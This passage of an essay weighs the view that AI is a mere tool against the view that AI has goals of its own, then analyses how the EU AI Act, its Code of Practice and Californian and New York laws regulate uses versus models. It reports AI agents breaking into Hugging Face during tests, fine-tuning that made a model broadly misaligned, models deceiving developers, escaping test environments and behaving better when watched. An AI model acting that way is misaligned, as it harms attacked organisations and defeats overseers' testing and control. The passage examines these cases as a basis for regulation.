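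Even finding a stored goal wouldn't be enough to decide between the two views, because the red door might be where the user sent the agent, and a good tool needs to keep track of its task. A high score on Everitt and colleagues' measure is ambiguous in the same way, since the hired chemist also puts all his skill into the job. To find goals that belong to the system itself, researchers would have to look for something the task doesn't explain.

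Researchers could combine the two earlier methods by finding out which harmless outcomes a model says it prefers, such as a horse over a kayak, and then setting it equally difficult tasks that lead to one or the other. If it used 90% of its ability to obtain the horse and 60% to obtain the kayak, its stated preferences would be affecting its effort. If this gap grew with capability, and remained when the researchers changed the prompt or the character the model was playing, it would count against the tool view's expectation that very capable systems can work without ends of their own. It would be even stronger evidence against that expectation if a model kept pursuing an outcome after its task had ended.

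Yudkowsky and Soares's view would be harder to defend if models learned to complete projects lasting months but showed no such gap and dropped each goal as soon as someone replaced it. Evidence that giving capable models new preferences regularly ruined their ability to do anything else would weaken the tool view's claim about particular ends.

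## Rules for uses and rules for models in the EU AI Act

Researchers may need years to find out whether capable models have goals of their own, but governments are already writing rules for these models. Governments can regulate how people use AI, the AI systems themselves, or both. The choice depends partly on the older question of whether any technology can be good or bad in itself. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates both uses and systems.

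### Are tools morally neutral?

Many people think that technology is morally neutral and that only its uses are good or bad. This view extends the worth claim about intelligence to everything people make. According to Heyndels (2023), philosophers rarely defend it explicitly, with the clear exception of Joseph Pitt. In *“Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill”; Values in and/or Around Technologies*, Pitt (2014) argues that values belong to people, and that someone who takes a gun apart will find metal and springs but no values.

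The best-known example on the other side is in Langdon Winner's 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* Winner wrote that the planner Robert Moses had road bridges on Long Island built too low for buses, which kept poor and Black New Yorkers, who relied on buses, away from a public beach. Other scholars have since called the story an urban legend. Even if it's true, Pitt can answer that the prejudice was in Moses rather than in the bridges.

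Pitt may be right about where values are, but this matters less for the law than it seems. A low bridge still stops buses after its planner has died, without anyone having to use it for that purpose, so a rule about uses would have no user to address. An essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) similarly points out that guns make certain killings much more likely, and that autonomous weapons can kill people by themselves. It also notes that the neutrality thesis is convenient for inventors, because it seems to absolve them of blame for what they create.

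### Klotz on intelligence as a liability

Klotz (2026) argues in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that general intelligence is dangerous even without a bad user or a bad goal. A generally intelligent species can change its surroundings in ways it can't fully predict, so every major ability brings a matching risk. For example, genetic engineering might cure a disease or create one. Klotz thinks a superintelligent machine would have the same problem even if it were well aligned, meaning that it pursued the goals people wanted it to.

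Klotz draws his evidence from evolution. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, without anything like general intelligence. When an asteroid wiped out most species 66 million years ago, the survivors tended to be small animals with flexible diets, many of which burrowed or lived in water. Mammals' brains grew larger only afterwards. Klotz also cites a study that found that larger-brained mammals face a greater risk of extinction because they breed slowly. He says only humans have created threats to their own existence, such as nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics.

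The comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair because they are a group of species, while *Homo sapiens* is only one. Mammals, also a group, have lasted roughly 200 million years. Klotz admits that we notice the ancient lineages that survived and overlook the equally simple ones that died out. The mass extinctions are also weak evidence, because they tested only somewhat larger brains. No species at the time had general intelligence or could have deflected an asteroid.

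The human record is also too short to settle the question. If we had run a 1 in 1,000 risk of wiping ourselves out each year since 1945, we would still have had a 92% chance of reaching 2026. At an annual risk of one in a million, we would almost certainly have got here, so our survival so far hardly helps us tell a very dangerous ability from a fairly safe one. This supports Klotz's modest conclusion that nobody has shown general intelligence to be good for long-term survival, but not his suggestion that it may do more harm than good. The evidence about mammals' brains also doesn't carry over to AI, because a machine has no pregnancy or litter size.

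His point about foresight doesn't depend on the crabs, though. In the 1930s, refrigerator makers adopted chemicals called CFCs because they were neither poisonous nor flammable. Nobody misused them, but chemists discovered decades later that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. People also used their intelligence to find that problem and help fix it, and Klotz considers this the most compelling objection. He replies that people seem to create such dangers faster than they learn to manage them.

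If Klotz is right, it isn't enough to ask whether a user means well. Under existing law, a farmer with a warehouse full of ammonium nitrate, which can explode, must follow safety rules because of how much he is storing, even if he only wants to fertilise his fields. The AI Act has rules for the purposes AI is used for and rules for powerful models themselves.

### Duties that follow the purpose

The Act imposes special duties on "high-risk" AI systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, which reproduces the Act's text, a system can be high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an independent safety assessment, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk if it is intended for use in a sensitive area listed in the Act, such as recruitment, credit, education or policing.

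Suppose a company builds three products on one language model. The first ranks job applicants, which makes it high-risk under the Act. The second suggests recipes and isn't high-risk. The third finds duplicate job applications. It is used in recruitment, but it may be exempt from the high-risk duties because it only performs a narrow procedural task. It would lose that exemption if it also profiled the applicants, for example by predicting from their data how reliable they are. All three products have the same intelligence, and the Act treats them differently only because of their purposes, which is very close to the tool view.

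The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that classification is based on the purpose specified by the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. A system can therefore be high-risk before anyone has used it. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*, adding a human reviewer doesn't change the classification. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider can't cite that oversight to call the system low-risk.

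This works well for a product with a definite job but less well for a chatbot that can do thousands, because a recruiter can paste CVs into it whatever its maker intended. The Act partly addresses this problem by giving the provider's duties to anyone who repurposes such a system for a high-risk use. But nobody could list in advance every purpose a very capable model might serve.

### Duties that follow the model

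The Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs in this category if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent. Providers have to tell the Commission about these models, then assess and reduce the risks, whatever customers use the models for.

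Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act starts with something easier. It presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, meaning single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. A common rule of thumb for estimating this number is

$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text would need

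$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 3.6 \times 10^{25}$$

operations, which is 3.6 times the threshold. With only 4 trillion tokens, the same network would need 9.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and fall just below it.

Crossing the threshold creates only a presumption, which a provider can contest with evidence about what the model can do, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The threshold will also go out of date. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability, a model just under the threshold will be as capable as one that used to need almost twice that much. Article 51 lets the Commission change the threshold for this reason. In a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the drafters of the safety chapter of the Act's code of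 practice say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They warn that the threshold, which covered a handful of models when the Act passed, might soon stop fitting that assumption.

We can also infer almost nothing about what a model tends to do from the amount of computation used to train it. Researchers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned by fine-tuning it on 6,000 examples of insecure code. If each example were 500 tokens long, the same fine-tuning would add about 7 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations to our hypothetical model's training, or one five-millionth of the original total. A regulator who looked only at computation could not distinguish the helpful model from the malicious one.

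### Capabilities and propensities in the Code of Practice

The code of practice does cover such tendencies. Independent experts drafted the voluntary code to help companies comply with the Act, and the Commission published it in July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta isn't on the list.

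That chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists where companies should look for systemic risk: 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other sources of risk. The capabilities include planning over long periods, hacking, evading human oversight and detecting when someone is testing the model. The propensities include using capabilities in harmful ways, disregarding the law and colluding with other AI systems. One propensity entry covers "goal-pursuing", harmful resistance to having goals changed, and "power-seeking". The third list covers the model's circumstances, such as how many people use it, which tools it can access and how easily someone could remove its guardrails.

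If intelligence is purely a tool, the first and third lists contain nearly everything a regulator needs. To judge the danger of a chainsaw, we ask what it can cut and who can get hold of one, not what it is inclined to cut. Someone who holds this view could still use part of the second list, since a tendency to state falsehoods, a discriminatory bias and unreliable performance are ordinary defects. But resistance to goal modification is hard to understand as a defect in something that has no goals.

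The fine-tuning experiments suggest that regulators should keep the second list anyway, because a model's tendencies can get much worse while many of its abilities stay the same. The drafters put "goal-pursuing" and "power-seeking" in quotation marks, which suggests they wanted companies to look for the behaviour without deciding whether the model really wants anything.

Propensities are harder to test than capabilities. Testers can find out whether a model can break into a computer by asking it to try, but to find out whether it would do so unasked, they have to give it other work and watch. If a model attempts an unrequested break-in once in every 100,000 tasks, testers who watch it do 1,000 tasks have only a 1% chance of seeing an attempt. They would need about 300,000 tasks for a 95% chance. But if customers give the model 50 million tasks a day, it will make about 500 attempts daily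 and, if 60% succeed, break into about 300 computers.

The code therefore sets standards for the tests themselves. Companies can meet them by using large samples, repeating the tests with different prompts and safeguards, and showing that the test conditions resemble real use. They can also take steps to make it harder for the model to evade oversight, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* adds that signatories must describe how they intend a model to behave, including which instructions take priority when they conflict. This gives testers something to compare the model's behaviour with, though it isn't evidence that the model behaves as intended.

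### What the Commission can do

The Act's duties start at different times. The table follows the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which includes the changes that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, made in July 2026.

| Date | What starts to apply | What the rule follows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring | The use |
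| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models | The model |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties | The model |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that generates sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material | The use, and the system that makes it possible |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties in areas such as recruitment and credit | The intended purpose |
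| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | The intended purpose |

As of December 2026, the Commission can already enforce the rules for powerful models, but the high-risk duties are still a year or more away. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. It does not mention lawmakers coming to prefer one approach. The largest fines are for banned practices. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) puts them at up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) gives the limit for general-purpose models as 3% of turnover or €15 million.

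The Commission can also demand information, test a model itself, order a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says its AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions and will use these powers if discussions aren't enough. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) calls a recall the Act's most severe measure and says the Commission had not publicly raised it over specific incidents before.

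The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about tests in which their models had attacked other organisations, including OpenAI's agents that broke into Hugging Face. Both the Act's rules for uses and its rules for models are hard to apply to these cases. Nobody had used the models to attack anyone, so there was no harmful purpose to regulate. The attacks also happened during testing, and the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, except for tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that legal experts therefore doubt that the Act applies. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the rules don't cover the test phase, but said they do apply once a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market.

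The exemption makes sense on the tool view, because a tool that hasn't left the workshop can't hurt the public. It makes much less sense if a system may try to escape, since the danger then begins before anyone sells it. The official's interpretation is a compromise in which the law applies only once a system has escaped. Nobody knows yet whether the courts will accept it. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Commission might open formal proceedings against the two companies in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The Commission said it had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

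### California, New York and one model with two names

American states have had a similar argument. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Our hypothetical model would have been too small for the bill to cover. SB 1047 would have required developers of the covered models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and keep the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, he objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill's rules did not depend on whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting or for important decisions.

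The second objection, that the law should follow the use, comes from the tool view. The first is only that size is a poor measure of danger, which is also a reason to test small models more carefully. Someone could accept that objection and want stricter rules for models than SB 1047 contained.

California then passed a milder law, SB 53, in 2025. It mainly requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Such deception is a propensity of the model and need not involve a user. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to disclose their safety plans and report incidents. Both laws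 apply even if no one misuses a model, but they rely more on disclosure than on rules for how developers train models.

Companies can also make their own rules about access. In September 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, with different safeguards. This treats risk as mainly a matter of who has access. It is a sensible way to prevent misuse, because a security researcher may need answers that would be dangerous to give a criminal. But it offers less protection against a model's own tendencies, because a model that tends to break into computers unasked may do so even when its user is honest.

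Under the EU's code, versions of a model with different safeguards generally count as the same model. When companies assess the model's risks, they should include the most advanced version that has few or no safeguards.

### Should the law regulate only uses?

There is a good case for regulating only uses. Most harm from AI happens in a particular setting, such as a hospital or a bank, where experienced regulators already know what can go wrong. The company that deploys a system there knows the setting much better than the developer does. Judges and inspectors can see whether a bank refused loans unfairly, but researchers can't yet agree how to tell whether a model has a goal. Rules about uses also don't need a threshold that goes out of date, and they leave researchers and small firms free to build things that may never hurt anyone. If Drexler is right that modest retraining can remove unwanted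 agency, ordinary product testing may catch most of the remaining problems.

Rules for uses need a user who is responsible for the harm, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no such user. A shop that deploys a chatbot to handle refunds can't inspect the training data that made it behave badly, and the flattering chatbots that worry Drexler can do harm without any misuse. Punishing misuse after a catastrophe may also be too late. Suppose 100 million people use a model and one in a million would misuse it to cause great harm. The police would have to find those 100 people, whereas the developer could add one safeguard for everyone. I find the case against rules for uses more convincing for the few most powerful models, and the case for them more convincing for nearly everything else.

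Someone can reach this conclusion without believing that AI systems have goals. Dynamite has no goals, but we still regulate the people who make it. So the tool view is compatible with strict rules for dangerous models, as long as the rules are based on what those models can do. People who hold the two views disagree more about what evidence to require and whether a model needs monitoring when nobody is using it.

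| | Tool view | Goal-structure view |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Punish misuse and set duties for risky purposes | Do the same, but don't expect users to answer for goals they didn't choose |
| Access | Control who can get dangerous capabilities | Also control what the system can reach, including during tests, and whether it can copy itself |
| Training | Require developers to fix ordinary defects | Examine what training rewards, and test again after any fine-tuning |
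| Developers | Hold them responsible for defects and careless sales | Also hold them responsible for what a system does unasked, even before release |
| Evidence to demand | Tests of capabilities, error rates and records of use | Also tests of propensities on long tasks, with changed prompts and after the task ends |
| What the rules miss if the view is wrong | Systems that pursue something nobody asked for, especially before anyone sells them | Misuse of obedient systems, if regulators spend their time looking for goals that aren't there |
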